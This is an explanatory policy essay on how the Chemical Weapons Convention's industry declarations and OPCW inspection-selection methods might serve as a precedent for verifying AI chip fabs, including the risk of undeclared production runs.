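# Chemical Weapons Convention Industry Inspections as a Precedent for Verifying Chip Fabs

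## The Convention's industry rules and the chip-fab problem

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now binds more than 190 countries (States Parties). Each State Party must destroy any chemical weapons it holds. It must also let international inspectors into some of its civilian chemical plants to check that the plants make only what the government has declared. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

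Some researchers who study how countries might police an agreement on artificial intelligence have recently proposed inspecting chip factories, known as fabs, much as the OPCW inspects chemical plants. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, so a country that had agreed to limits on AI could evade them by making chips in secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the OPCW as one of five precedents for an AI agreement. It concludes that inspection powers were vital to the OPCW, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme. This is a good argument for having inspectors, but it leaves open whether inspectors who walk through a declared factory can find a product that its owner left out of the declaration.

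### What the Convention bans, and why it reaches ordinary companies

The legal definition of a chemical weapon covers much more than shells full of nerve gas. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that every toxic chemical counts as a weapon, and so does every precursor (a chemical used to make a toxic one), unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The four permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel; and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that it makes prohibition the default.

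A plain list of banned poisons would have failed for two reasons. First, chemists can invent new agents. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives this as one reason for the broad wording, since the drafters wanted to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had yet made. Second, many chemicals are dual use, meaning they have both peaceful and military uses. Chlorine is the standard example. It is widely used in industry and appears on none of the Convention's lists, but attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes. Banning chlorine outright would shut down a good deal of ordinary manufacturing, but leaving it out of the treaty would keep an obvious weapon legal.

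Purpose, however, is a poor thing to send an inspector to look for. The Convention therefore adds three lists, called Schedules, which pick out the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. They sort chemicals by their danger as weapons and by the extent of their peaceful use:

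- Schedule 1 holds the warfare agents themselves and their closest precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. Nitrogen mustard is on it, and one form, chlormethine, is also a cancer drug.
- Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of ballpoint pen ink, is one reaction step away from sulfur mustard.
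- Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and according to the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) it now goes into foams, coatings, plastics and medicines.

The Convention also covers many plants that handle nothing on the Schedules. Governments must declare each "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), a plant site that makes unscheduled organic chemicals above a set tonnage. The worry is that reactors that make a harmless organic chemical this month could be used to make something else next month.

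A nuclear weapon needs a large, specialised and costly industrial base. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that then advised the US Congress, observed in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) that chemical agents need only commercial equipment that almost any country can buy, and that nearly all their ingredients have lawful uses in pesticides, pharmaceuticals, plastics or paints. The Office expected the treaty to cover more than 25,000 plants worldwide. Its preliminary figures for plants in the United States with large enough quantities to be covered were 200 to 300 handling a Schedule 2 chemical, about 1,000 making a Schedule 3 chemical, and at least 10,000 making unscheduled ones. The rules can also cover firms that only use a Schedule 2 chemical, and the Office named carmakers, paper mills and electronics companies among them.

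The Convention binds governments, so a company's duties come from its own country's law. Each State Party sets up a National Authority, the government office that collects declarations from companies, forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague and escorts inspectors. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, compiles the declarations and carries out the inspections. It answers to an Executive Council of 41 States Parties and to a yearly conference of all of them. If a plant breaks the rules, the government of the country where it operates is responsible, even if a foreign company owns the plant.

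An Article VI inspection is a routine visit to a declared facility. The OPCW describes it as a cooperative event at which the team verifies the declaration without taking an investigative approach. A State Party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, which the suspected state may not refuse.

### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

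Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War and then successfully lobbied the US Senate against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment dates the industry's change in position to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange showed companies that military work could damage their reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of US production capacity, endorsed a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no money at stake. The association also preferred helping to write the treaty to having one imposed on it, and it could see that opposing a ban would look bad.

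Trial inspections helped move supporters of a ban towards accepting foreign inspectors inside factories. In 1988 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum negotiating the treaty, urged its members to hold trial inspections at home and report the results. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) described the first American trial, in which officials from the US arms control agency spent three days at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. The plant had volunteered under an agreement with the manufacturers' association. By then, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had held their own trials.

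*Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) analysed more than 40 of these trials for the US arms control agency. The report acknowledges that the trials were limited because each country inspected itself, with its own citizens. They therefore revealed little about how a company would behave with a competitor's compatriots in the control room. Soviet delegations did visit two working commercial plants in the United States under a separate bilateral deal, one owned by Akzo and one by DuPont. The trials had also not settled what an inspection would consist of. Cost estimates for the same Schedule 2 plant ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five, a roughly fivefold difference in effort that Ross and colleagues attribute to the lack of agreed procedures.

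At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity, and trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work for the ban. An industry forum then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, called these meetings highly useful and wrote that the industry's support depended on adequate protection for business secrets. He also found that the trial inspections resolved problems over confidential information fastest where the inspectors and the plant's staff got along.

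In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspection. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making listed chemicals, and most of those were in Western countries. The associations proposed that every plant in the world capable of making an agent or its precursors be subject to random inspection. This would spread the burden more fairly, and any single plant would face only a small chance of a visit. Governments adopted part of the proposal, which is why the treaty covers OCPFs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they did not go further because the United States grew worried about sensitive military sites that handled the same chemicals, and some developing countries wanted to spare their young chemical industries.

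The Office's study came out in August 1993, after the treaty was signed but before the US Senate had voted on it. Two congressional intelligence committees had requested the study, which examined how the treaty would affect American companies. Its findings were fairly reassuring for large firms, which already filed many environmental reports, and less so for small ones. The industry worried most about trade secrets. The Office thought that companies could manage the risk with preparation, and that inspections might add only marginally to the existing threat of industrial espionage. These were forecasts, since no OPCW inspector had yet visited a plant. The study also found that many companies knew little about their coming obligations. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the subject, 110 took part.

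### How a fab works

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across in advanced plants. Machines lay down a film, cover it with a light-sensitive coating, project a pattern onto the coating and etch the pattern into the film. They repeat this process for each layer of the chip. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers and takes roughly a thousand steps to make, so a wafer typically spends about three months in the fab. A separate plate, called a photomask, carries the pattern for each layer. A complete set of masks costs millions of dollars and works for only one chip design.

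Wafers travel in groups called lots, usually of up to 25, inside sealed pods that overhead vehicles carry from machine to machine. Software tracks every lot, routes it to the next machine and loads the right recipe. Many advanced fabs belong to foundries, companies that make chips to their customers' designs, and a foundry processes lots for many customers at the same time. A machine may finish one lot for phone processors and start another for AI chips minutes later, and the pods look the same to a visitor.

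Few fabs can make advanced AI chips. The number depends on the cutoff, which industry usually sets by "node", a label for each generation of manufacturing process. With the cutoff at the 7-nanometre node, a rough count from company announcements gives about a dozen sites. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's AI chips, has four in Taiwan and one in Arizona. Samsung has two in South Korea. Intel has sites in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has fabs in Shanghai. Together these hold nearly all the known capacity. Several of the sites contain more than one fab, newer projects in Texas and Japan would add to the list, and Chinese capacity outside SMIC is hard to judge from abroad.

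### The undeclared run

Suppose an agreement required each of these fabs to declare what it makes. An undeclared run is a batch of chips that a declared fab makes but leaves out of its declaration. The fab might keep the lots out of its records, record them as scrap and ship them anyway, or record AI chips as another customer's product.

A government that wanted extra chips would probably find it easier to make them in a fab that inspectors already knew about than to build a secret one. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on machines that very few companies can supply, so it would be hard to build one unnoticed.

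About sixty of the largest AI chips fit on one wafer, so a 25-wafer lot holds some 1,500 chips before defects. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month handles 800 such lots. A hundred thousand chips, enough for a large data centre, would take around 1,700 wafers, or 3,300 if half the chips failed, which is still under 1.5 percent of what the fab starts in a year. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Convention's declarations to allow an error of a few percentage points. With the same tolerance at a fab, an undeclared run of this size could pass as a bookkeeping error.

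The chemical industry's closest match to a chip foundry is the multipurpose batch plant, where workers load raw materials into a reactor, run a reaction, empty the vessel and set it up for the next product. In 1993 the United States had about 230 custom chemical companies, many of them making small batches to order for larger firms. They often could not say what they would be producing in the coming year, a problem foundries share. Both kinds of factory make lawful goods on equipment that could also make restricted ones, and both guard process knowledge valuable to competitors. Cheating could also be hidden in similar ways. The Office warned that a cheat could cover the traces of a nerve agent by running a related commercial product, such as the pesticide methyl-parathion, through the same reactors.

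The comparison is weaker when it comes to what inspectors look for. Sarin is the same chemical wherever it is found, and a trace of it in a pesticide plant needs explaining. *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a guidance page from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, includes among the aims of an inspection a check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals are present, which is the closest the OPCW's routine work comes to a search for an undeclared run. An undeclared AI chip may be identical to a declared one, made with the same masks and materials, so that only the chip count differs from the declaration. Chemical analysis has no counterpart in a fab inspection unless the run uses a design that the fab never declared.

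Routine inspections are cooperative, which is another reason for caution. An OPCW team arrives to confirm a declaration, and a fab with something to hide would presumably submit one that looked consistent. The analogy therefore depends heavily on how far chemical inspectors can go beyond the paperwork in practice.

Fabs are easier to inspect than chemical plants in some respects. There are about a dozen fabs to cover, compared with 25,000 chemical sites, so an inspectorate could visit each one often or station inspectors there permanently. The Office expected the OPCW to have between 250 and 400 inspectors for the whole world, so most plants would rarely be inspected. A batch of chemicals may be gone within days, but a batch of wafers has to stay in the fab for months, and an inspector who visits at any point in that time could in principle find it.

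The politics may be harder to copy than the procedures. Taiwan has more of the relevant fabs than anywhere else, but it is not a party to the Convention because most governments do not recognise it as a state. A fab agreement on the same model would begin without the government that hosts its most important sites. Chemical manufacturers could back a ban in 1978 partly because they had stopped making the banned product, whereas AI chips are among the most valuable things that the leading foundries sell. The Convention lets a company go on making thiodiglycol as long as it declares the amounts and the chemical really is used for ink. Foundries might likewise consent to a rule that only counted chips, but a cap on production would require a concession that the chemical industry never had to make.

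## Deciding what has to be declared

OPCW inspectors check a plant against a declaration that its government has already filed, so the rules for declarations limit what an inspection can find. The treaty's Verification Annex sets out these rules in Part VI for Schedule 1, Part VII for Schedule 2, Part VIII for Schedule 3 and Part IX for OCPFs. Each part requires less paperwork than the one before.

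Schedule 1 chemicals have the fewest sites and the strictest rules. Governments may make them only in small amounts, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and inspectors may visit every declared facility. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists only 24 States Parties with such facilities planned for 2026. The duty to declare other chemicals depends on tonnage.

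### Two thresholds

A government must declare a site once the site's yearly activity passes a threshold. The site becomes inspectable by the OPCW once that activity passes a second, usually higher, threshold. The figures below come from the treaty text, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

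| Class | Activity that counts | Declare above | Inspectable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred chemical | Making, processing or consuming | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other chemicals | Making, processing or consuming | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Making, processing or consuming | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Making | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, all unscheduled organic chemicals together | Making by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
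| OCPF with a PSF plant | Making one PSF chemical by synthesis | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A PSF plant makes an unscheduled organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. These plants have a lower threshold for declaration than other OCPFs, presumably because the classic nerve and mustard agents contain these elements. The declaration threshold applies to any of the past three years or the year ahead under Schedule 2, to the past year or the year ahead under Schedule 3, and only to the past year under Part IX.

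*Thresholds*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes the inspection threshold as generally ten times the declaration threshold. That is right for Schedule 2, but the ratio is under seven for Schedule 3 and PSF plants, and the two thresholds are the same for other OCPFs. Parts VII to IX do not explain the gap. The likely reason is that a form takes a company some hours, while an inspection occupies inspectors, government escorts and plant staff for days. A low declaration threshold also lets the Technical Secretariat see small producers before they grow. The drawback is that a company making nine tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must report it but will not get a routine Schedule 2 inspection.

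The tonnages apply to plants and plant sites, which the Convention defines. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that holds one or more production units, such as a reactor and its fittings. A plant site is one or more plants under a single operational control, together with shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. A mixed plant site has activities that fall under more than one Part of the Annex. These may be in separate plants or in a single multipurpose plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical at one time of year and an unscheduled chemical at another. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) advises governments to declare a mixed site under every Part that applies.

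### What each declaration contains

The main declaration covers the year just ended and is due within 90 days, at the end of March. It includes national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by trading partner. It also describes individual sites, in much more detail for some classes than for others:

- For a Schedule 2 site, the government reports each plant's location, main activities and production capacity. It gives the amount of each chemical that the site made, processed, consumed, imported or exported, and what the chemical was for.
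- For a Schedule 3 site, it reports the purpose and a production range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.
- For an OCPF, it reports the name, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and a production range. It does not have to name a single chemical. Broad product codes describe the activities instead.

Governments must also declare planned activity, by early October for Schedule 1 and by 1 November for Schedules 2 and 3. If a company later adds something, such as a new Schedule 2 chemical, the government must report it at least five days before work starts. Governments do not have to declare planned activity at OCPFs.

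Companies supply the data, so National Authorities set them their own, earlier deadlines. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* asks Indian firms for their annual forms by 31 January, which leaves two months to check them. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

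Part IX leaves out sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, which are compounds of just carbon and hydrogen. The exclusion applies only to whole sites. If a refinery also makes MTBE, a petrol additive that contains oxygen, it loses the exclusion and its entire hydrocarbon output counts towards the 200 tonnes. The OPCW's handbook reports that some National Authorities missed this and declared the wrong production range or number of plants. Part IX does not explain the exclusion. Hydrocarbons may be excluded because refineries are large continuous plants that would be hard to switch to another product. Governments may also not have wanted foreign inspectors in explosives works, many of which serve the military.

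### A worked example

Suppose one company runs three plants on one site and makes the same amounts every year:

- 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the ink ingredient, which is in Schedule 2, part B;
- 150 tonnes of triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical found in cosmetics;
- 260 tonnes of aspirin, which is unscheduled and contains no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

The government must declare all three chemicals because each exceeds its declaration threshold, which is 1 tonne for thiodiglycol, 30 tonnes for triethanolamine and 200 tonnes for aspirin. The site is open to inspection because the aspirin, the most harmless of the three, also reaches its inspection threshold, while neither scheduled chemical does. An inspection under Part IX would concentrate on the aspirin plant, and inspectors would need their hosts' agreement for any access to the other two plants.

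At 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the site would also become inspectable under Schedule 2. If the company bought its aspirin in bulk and only pressed it into tablets, no synthesis would take place, and the site would be declarable but not inspectable.

### How declarations go wrong

Many governments file late. For 2024, 90 States Parties had something to declare and 21 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025, according to the OPCW's April 2026 note. Belgium filed a day late and Kuwait almost a year late. For 2025, 66 States Parties with something to declare filed on time, down from 69 for 2024. Ireland, which hosts one of Intel's advanced fabs, has missed the deadline three years in a row.

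The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) lists 48 late declarations for 2003, 8 for 2018 and 28 for 2019, whose forms were due in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. These figures understate the delays, because a government that files one part on time counts as punctual even if the rest arrives late. Eight governments that had declared activities for 2022 filed nothing for 2023, and the Secretariat had to ask them whether the activities were still declarable. Still, China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan all met the last two deadlines, so the late filers probably account for a modest share of the world's chemical output.

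Wrong information can waste more effort than late information. Some National Authorities used to leave a closed OCPF out of their yearly update, assuming this removed it from the list. The Secretariat instead assumed that production there had not changed, and inspectors went to sites that no longer had anything to declare. In 2008 the Secretariat recommended that governments replace the whole list every year. They now update about 99 percent of entries this way, and the number of unnecessary inspections has fallen. Governments also make the opposite error, sometimes discovering and declaring a Schedule 2 or 3 site only after it has operated for several years.

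A badly drawn site boundary can leave a factory undeclared and uninspected. Suppose two business units in one complex each make 150 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals. As one plant site they make 300 tonnes, and the OPCW may inspect them. As two plant sites they each fall below 200 tonnes, and neither has to be declared. The boundary depends on who runs the plants, not on who owns them or where the fence stands. *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), notes that the treaty has no criterion for operational control and suggests that companies look at who is responsible for budgets, profits and production planning. A company has to be able to document the boundary it chose. Within a site, firms also commonly make the mistake of counting each set of equipment as a separate plant.

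Trade figures should provide a check on all this, since every export from one State Party to another is also an import, but the two reports often disagree. The handbook calls these mismatches a major and long-standing problem. Many have innocent causes. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries report it in different years. Governments also need not report mixtures with 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. An exporting country that overlooks this rule may report 50 tonnes for a 200-tonne shipment at 25 percent strength, while the importing country correctly reports nothing. Other mismatches come from clerical errors, weak national laws and traders who do not know the rules.

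States Parties also disagreed about what "import" and "export" meant. In 2008, eleven years after the treaty entered into force, they agreed on a voluntary guideline that defines both as physical movement across a border, excluding goods in transit. Mismatches between declared imports and exports persist, and the OPCW (2025) reported that 28 participants from 16 countries met in Madrid in October 2024 to compare ways of resolving them. A false report would be hard to distinguish from so many unintentional mismatches.

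### Adding a chemical to the list

Even an accurate declaration can omit a dangerous chemical if the Schedules are out of date. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The general purpose criterion already banned using the agent as a weapon, but no Schedule listed it, so governments did not have to include its production in their Schedule 1 declarations.

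The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A State Party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council favours the proposal, it passes unless a State Party objects within another 90 days, in which case the yearly conference decides. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies governments, so even an uncontested proposal can take about a year.

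The Novichok agents took longer to add to the Schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own. The conference adopted both in November 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's handbook, this was the first change to the Schedules since the Convention entered into force. The OPCW's current edition of the treaty gives the effective date as 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

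### What a fab would declare

A fab agreement would need its own version of the Schedules and thresholds. Governments could base what a fab must declare on the performance of its chips, its process generation or the number of wafers it handles.

Performance is the measure most relevant to an AI agreement. US export rules already use a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia was soon selling China the A800, which had the same computing power but slower links. The United States took a year to close that loophole. Performance would also be hard for a fab to declare, because it makes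 bare chips whose final performance depends partly on clock speed, memory and packaging. The customer or another company may decide these later, so a foundry would need its customers' help to fill in the form correctly.

Process generation is much easier for a fab to report, and hard to hide from anyone who sees the machines, but it is a crude criterion. A rule based on the 7-nanometre node would cover phone processors along with AI chips and miss some useful AI chips made on older processes. OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, on Nvidia's V100, which TSMC made on a 12-nanometre process. Node names are also marketing labels, so a treaty would have to define the cutoff by something measurable, such as transistor density.

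Wafer counts are a fab's closest equivalent to the Convention's tonnages. Wafers are easy to count, but the total does not show which chips are on them. The thresholds would also have to be very low. If 1,700 wafers can supply a large data centre and that number is the threshold for inspection, Schedule 2's tenfold gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds would put the declaration threshold at 170. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month reaches 170 in about six hours. Every advanced fab would pass both thresholds almost at once, so having two would serve little purpose.

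A workable declaration would probably combine all three measures. Process generation would determine which fabs had to declare. Those fabs would report how many wafers they started, scrapped and shipped for each mask set. Chip performance would determine which mask sets counted as controlled products.

A fab's declared figures would have to be more exact than those the Convention requires. Governments round quantities of scheduled chemicals to three significant figures. Under the same rule, a fab that started 240,000 wafers a year could be off by 500, enough for about 30,000 large AI chips before defects. The fab would also need to report unfinished wafers, since about three months' worth, or some 60,000, would still be in production at the end of the year. If the declaration left them out, starts and shipments would not match, and the gap could be many times larger than an undeclared run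 hidden within it.

The Convention requires notice of late changes before work begins. Chip production is slow enough that a fab could report a new mask set on the day it started the first wafers and still give inspectors nearly three months before finished chips came out.

The fab equivalent of an OCPF would be a plant that can make AI chips but declares none, such as an advanced fab that produces only phone processors. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a US rule, explains that governments declare OCPFs because of what those sites could make. The same reasoning applies strongly to fabs, because a plant with no declared AI chips would be a natural place for an undeclared run. But the OCPF form would be a poor model, because plants report their output on it as a range and don't name their products. A range of 100,000 to 300,000 wafers would be almost useless for finding 1,700 missing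 wafers. Fabs that could make AI chips but declare none should report as much as fabs that declare them.

Memory fabs might be excluded, as hydrocarbon sites are under Part IX, because their production lines are poorly suited to making processors. As in Part IX, a site should lose the exclusion as soon as it makes anything else. Fabs that make high-bandwidth memory should arguably be declared anyway, because AI chips depend on that memory, which makes it more like a precursor than a harmless by-product. Site boundaries would also need care, since inspectors could lose track of wafers moved between neighbouring fabs that were declared as separate sites.

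Chip definitions would also go out of date much faster than chemical ones. Sarin is as toxic now as it was when German chemists first made it in 1938. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, by contrast, went from about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2017 to about 990 trillion in 2022. A cutoff that covered only the best chips in 2017 would have covered a gaming card five years later. The cutoff would need to rise as chips improved, but it might sometimes need to fall if better software let developers do more with weaker chips.

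Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of chips about once a year, so a change that took as long as the Novichok amendment would arrive two generations late. Governments could let a technical committee revise the performance cutoff on a fixed date each year and keep the slower procedure for deciding which fabs must declare. They have never given the OPCW that kind of power over the Schedules. Countries whose companies sell chips just below the cutoff would also have a commercial reason to oppose giving a committee that power.

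## Choosing which sites to inspect

The OPCW is allowed to inspect about 5,000 declared sites and inspects about 4 percent of them in a year. The Convention has separate selection rules for each class of site, so the odds of an inspection vary widely. The 2024 figures below come from the OPCW (2025). The last column is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections.

| Class | Inspectable sites | Share inspected in 2024 | Average wait at that rate |
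|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 3% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 3% | 32 years |

### Schedule 2: one visit to every site, then more by risk

Part VII of the Verification Annex requires the Technical Secretariat to visit every inspectable Schedule 2 site at least once. During this initial visit, inspectors assess the site's risk by considering how toxic its chemicals and end products are, how much it stores, how much it could produce, and how easily its staff could switch to making a toxic agent. The Secretariat uses the assessment to decide how often to return. It may visit a site at most twice a year and must time its visits unpredictably.

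Inspectors judge a Schedule 2 site's risk after seeing it, which they can't do for an OCPF they have never visited. Part VII also sets no limit on the number of visits to any one country, but it leaves a lot to the Secretariat's judgement. In 2024, 27 years after the treaty entered into force, governments were still discussing how to select Schedule 2 sites and assess their risk.

### Random selection for everything else

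At the 2024 rate, inspecting every OCPF once would take more than 30 years. Parts VIII and IX therefore require the Secretariat to choose Schedule 3 and OCPF sites at random, with weights that make some sites more likely to be chosen than others. Random selection also lets the Secretariat send a team to a plant without implying that it suspects anyone, and every owner knows that a visit is possible.

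According to *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a briefing for diplomats (Gulay and Forman, 2015), when OCPF inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then drew a plant within that country. The only plant in one country was therefore a thousand times more likely to be inspected than any single plant in a country with a thousand.

A revision in 2007, which the Secretariat used for inspections from 2008 to 2011, replaced the two steps with a single draw among plant sites. A site's odds of selection now depended on how many sites its country had and on a score for the site's relevance to the Convention. Governments wanted still more of the visits to go to the most relevant sites, but without making companies fill in longer forms. In response, the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) recalibrated the score to match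 what inspectors had found on earlier visits and divided the sites into pools. The Secretariat has used this method since January 2012. In 2019 it adjusted the method so that a recently inspected site was less likely to be selected again soon.

The method is officially interim. Part IX lists three things that should influence the draw: geographical balance, the Secretariat's information about a site, and proposals from governments. The formula covers only geography and site information because States Parties have not agreed on how governments' proposals should count.

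### The A15 score

The A15 score estimates how relevant an OCPF site is for inspection. It is the product of five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals, including PSF plants | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
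| G | The site's main product group, by declared code | 1 for codes 511–513, 524, 531–533, 551, 553, 554, 562, 592, 593 and 597; 3 for 514, 516, 522, 523, 525, 571–575, 579, 581–583, 598 and 599; 7 for 515, 541, 542 and 591 |
| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 1 if it has none; 7 if it has at least one |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

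The product codes follow an international classification of traded goods. The four codes worth 7 points cover medicines, pesticides and a family of complex organic compounds, many of which contain phosphorus. Plastics are worth 3 points, and soaps, paints, perfumes and fertilisers are worth 1. The number of plants, N, is raised to the power 1.5, so a site with twice as many plants scores about 2.8 times as high.

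The production factor rises to 3 for medium-sized sites and falls back to 1 for the largest. The OPCW's description of the method gives no reason for this. A plausible reason is that the largest sites, such as refineries, tend to be continuous plants that are hard to switch to another product. A site making a few thousand tonnes is more likely to have multipurpose batch reactors and is still big enough to produce a militarily useful amount. The smallest sites may be just as flexible but can make less.

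For example, a site might have four plants, at least one of them a PSF plant, make 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year, and never have had an inspection. Four to the power 1.5 is 8, so its score would be 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. If inspectors had last visited three years ago, the last factor would be 0.3 and the score 352.8. A single plant that makes 500 tonnes of a soap ingredient scores 1. The OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low.

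Every input to the score except the date of the last inspection comes from the government's own declaration. If the pesticide site's declaration omitted its PSF plant's phosphorus chemistry, the score would fall from 1,176 to 168. A company that mistakenly counted each set of equipment as a separate plant, and so declared eight plants instead of four, would nearly triple its score.

The formula also has no factor for anything suspicious. Production figures that vary sharply from year to year, or that don't fit the site's reported trade, have no effect on the score unless they change one of the five inputs. The Secretariat would struggle to add such a factor at present. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, nearly a third of the roughly 90 countries that submit declarations send them in non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and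 staff have to type in the data. The report recommends using AI to digitise the declarations and suggests that the Secretariat also consider it for detecting anomalies and drafting risk assessments.

### Pools and probabilities

The Secretariat does not simply visit the sites with the highest scores. It first sorts each country's inspectable OCPF sites into four pools:

- Pool A holds the top-scoring third of the country's sites that have never had an inspection.
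- Pool B holds the middle third.
- Pool C holds the lowest-scoring third.
- Pool D holds the sites that inspectors have already visited.

It then merges the pools across countries into one worldwide pool A, one pool B and so on. A fixed share of the year's OCPF inspections goes to pool D as repeat visits. Pool A gets 85 percent of the rest, pool B 10 percent and pool C 5 percent. The 2015 budget allowed 169 OCPF inspections, of which 34 were repeat visits. That left 135, or about 115 for pool A, 13 for pool B and 7 for pool C. The OPCW describes the split as a balance between targeting and deterrence, since even the owner of a low-priority plant cannot rule out a visit.

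The time factor in the score matters mainly within pool D, because it equals 1 for any site that inspectors have never visited. A mixed plant site also enters pool D if inspectors have visited it under a different part of the Annex, for example to check a Schedule 2 chemical, because the Secretariat then counts it as already inspected in the OCPF draw.

Within each pool, a site's chance depends partly on its country. Every country gets two kinds of points:

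- Geographical points = 1 + √n ÷ 2, where n is the number of sites the country has in the pool.
- Technical points = 1 + √S ÷ 2, where S is the sum of those sites' A15 scores.

The Secretariat calculates each country's share of the geographical points and its share of the technical points for all countries in the pool. The probability that any one draw will pick a site in a given country is the average of that country's two shares. Within the country, the Secretariat splits the geographical share equally among the sites and the technical share in proportion to their scores. A site's probability of selection in one draw is therefore half the sum of its two portions.

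The square roots favour countries with few sites. In a pool of two countries, for example, one might have 16 sites and the other a single site, all scoring 100.

| | Country with 16 sites | Country with 1 site |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical points | 1 + √16 ÷ 2 = 3 | 1 + √1 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| Geographical share | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Technical points | 1 + √1,600 ÷ 2 = 21 | 1 + √100 ÷ 2 = 6 |
| Technical share | 77.8% | 22.2% |
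| Chance per draw, whole country | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| Chance per draw, each site | 4.5% | 27.8% |

In this example, a site's country affects its chance of selection far more than its chemistry does. The lone site is about six times more likely to be selected than any one of the other 16, although all 17 look equally relevant. If its score were 1 instead of 100, it would still be four times more likely.

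The rounding rules soften this a little. If a country has only one uninspected site, that site goes into pool B whatever its score, and pool B gets a tenth of the first-time visits.

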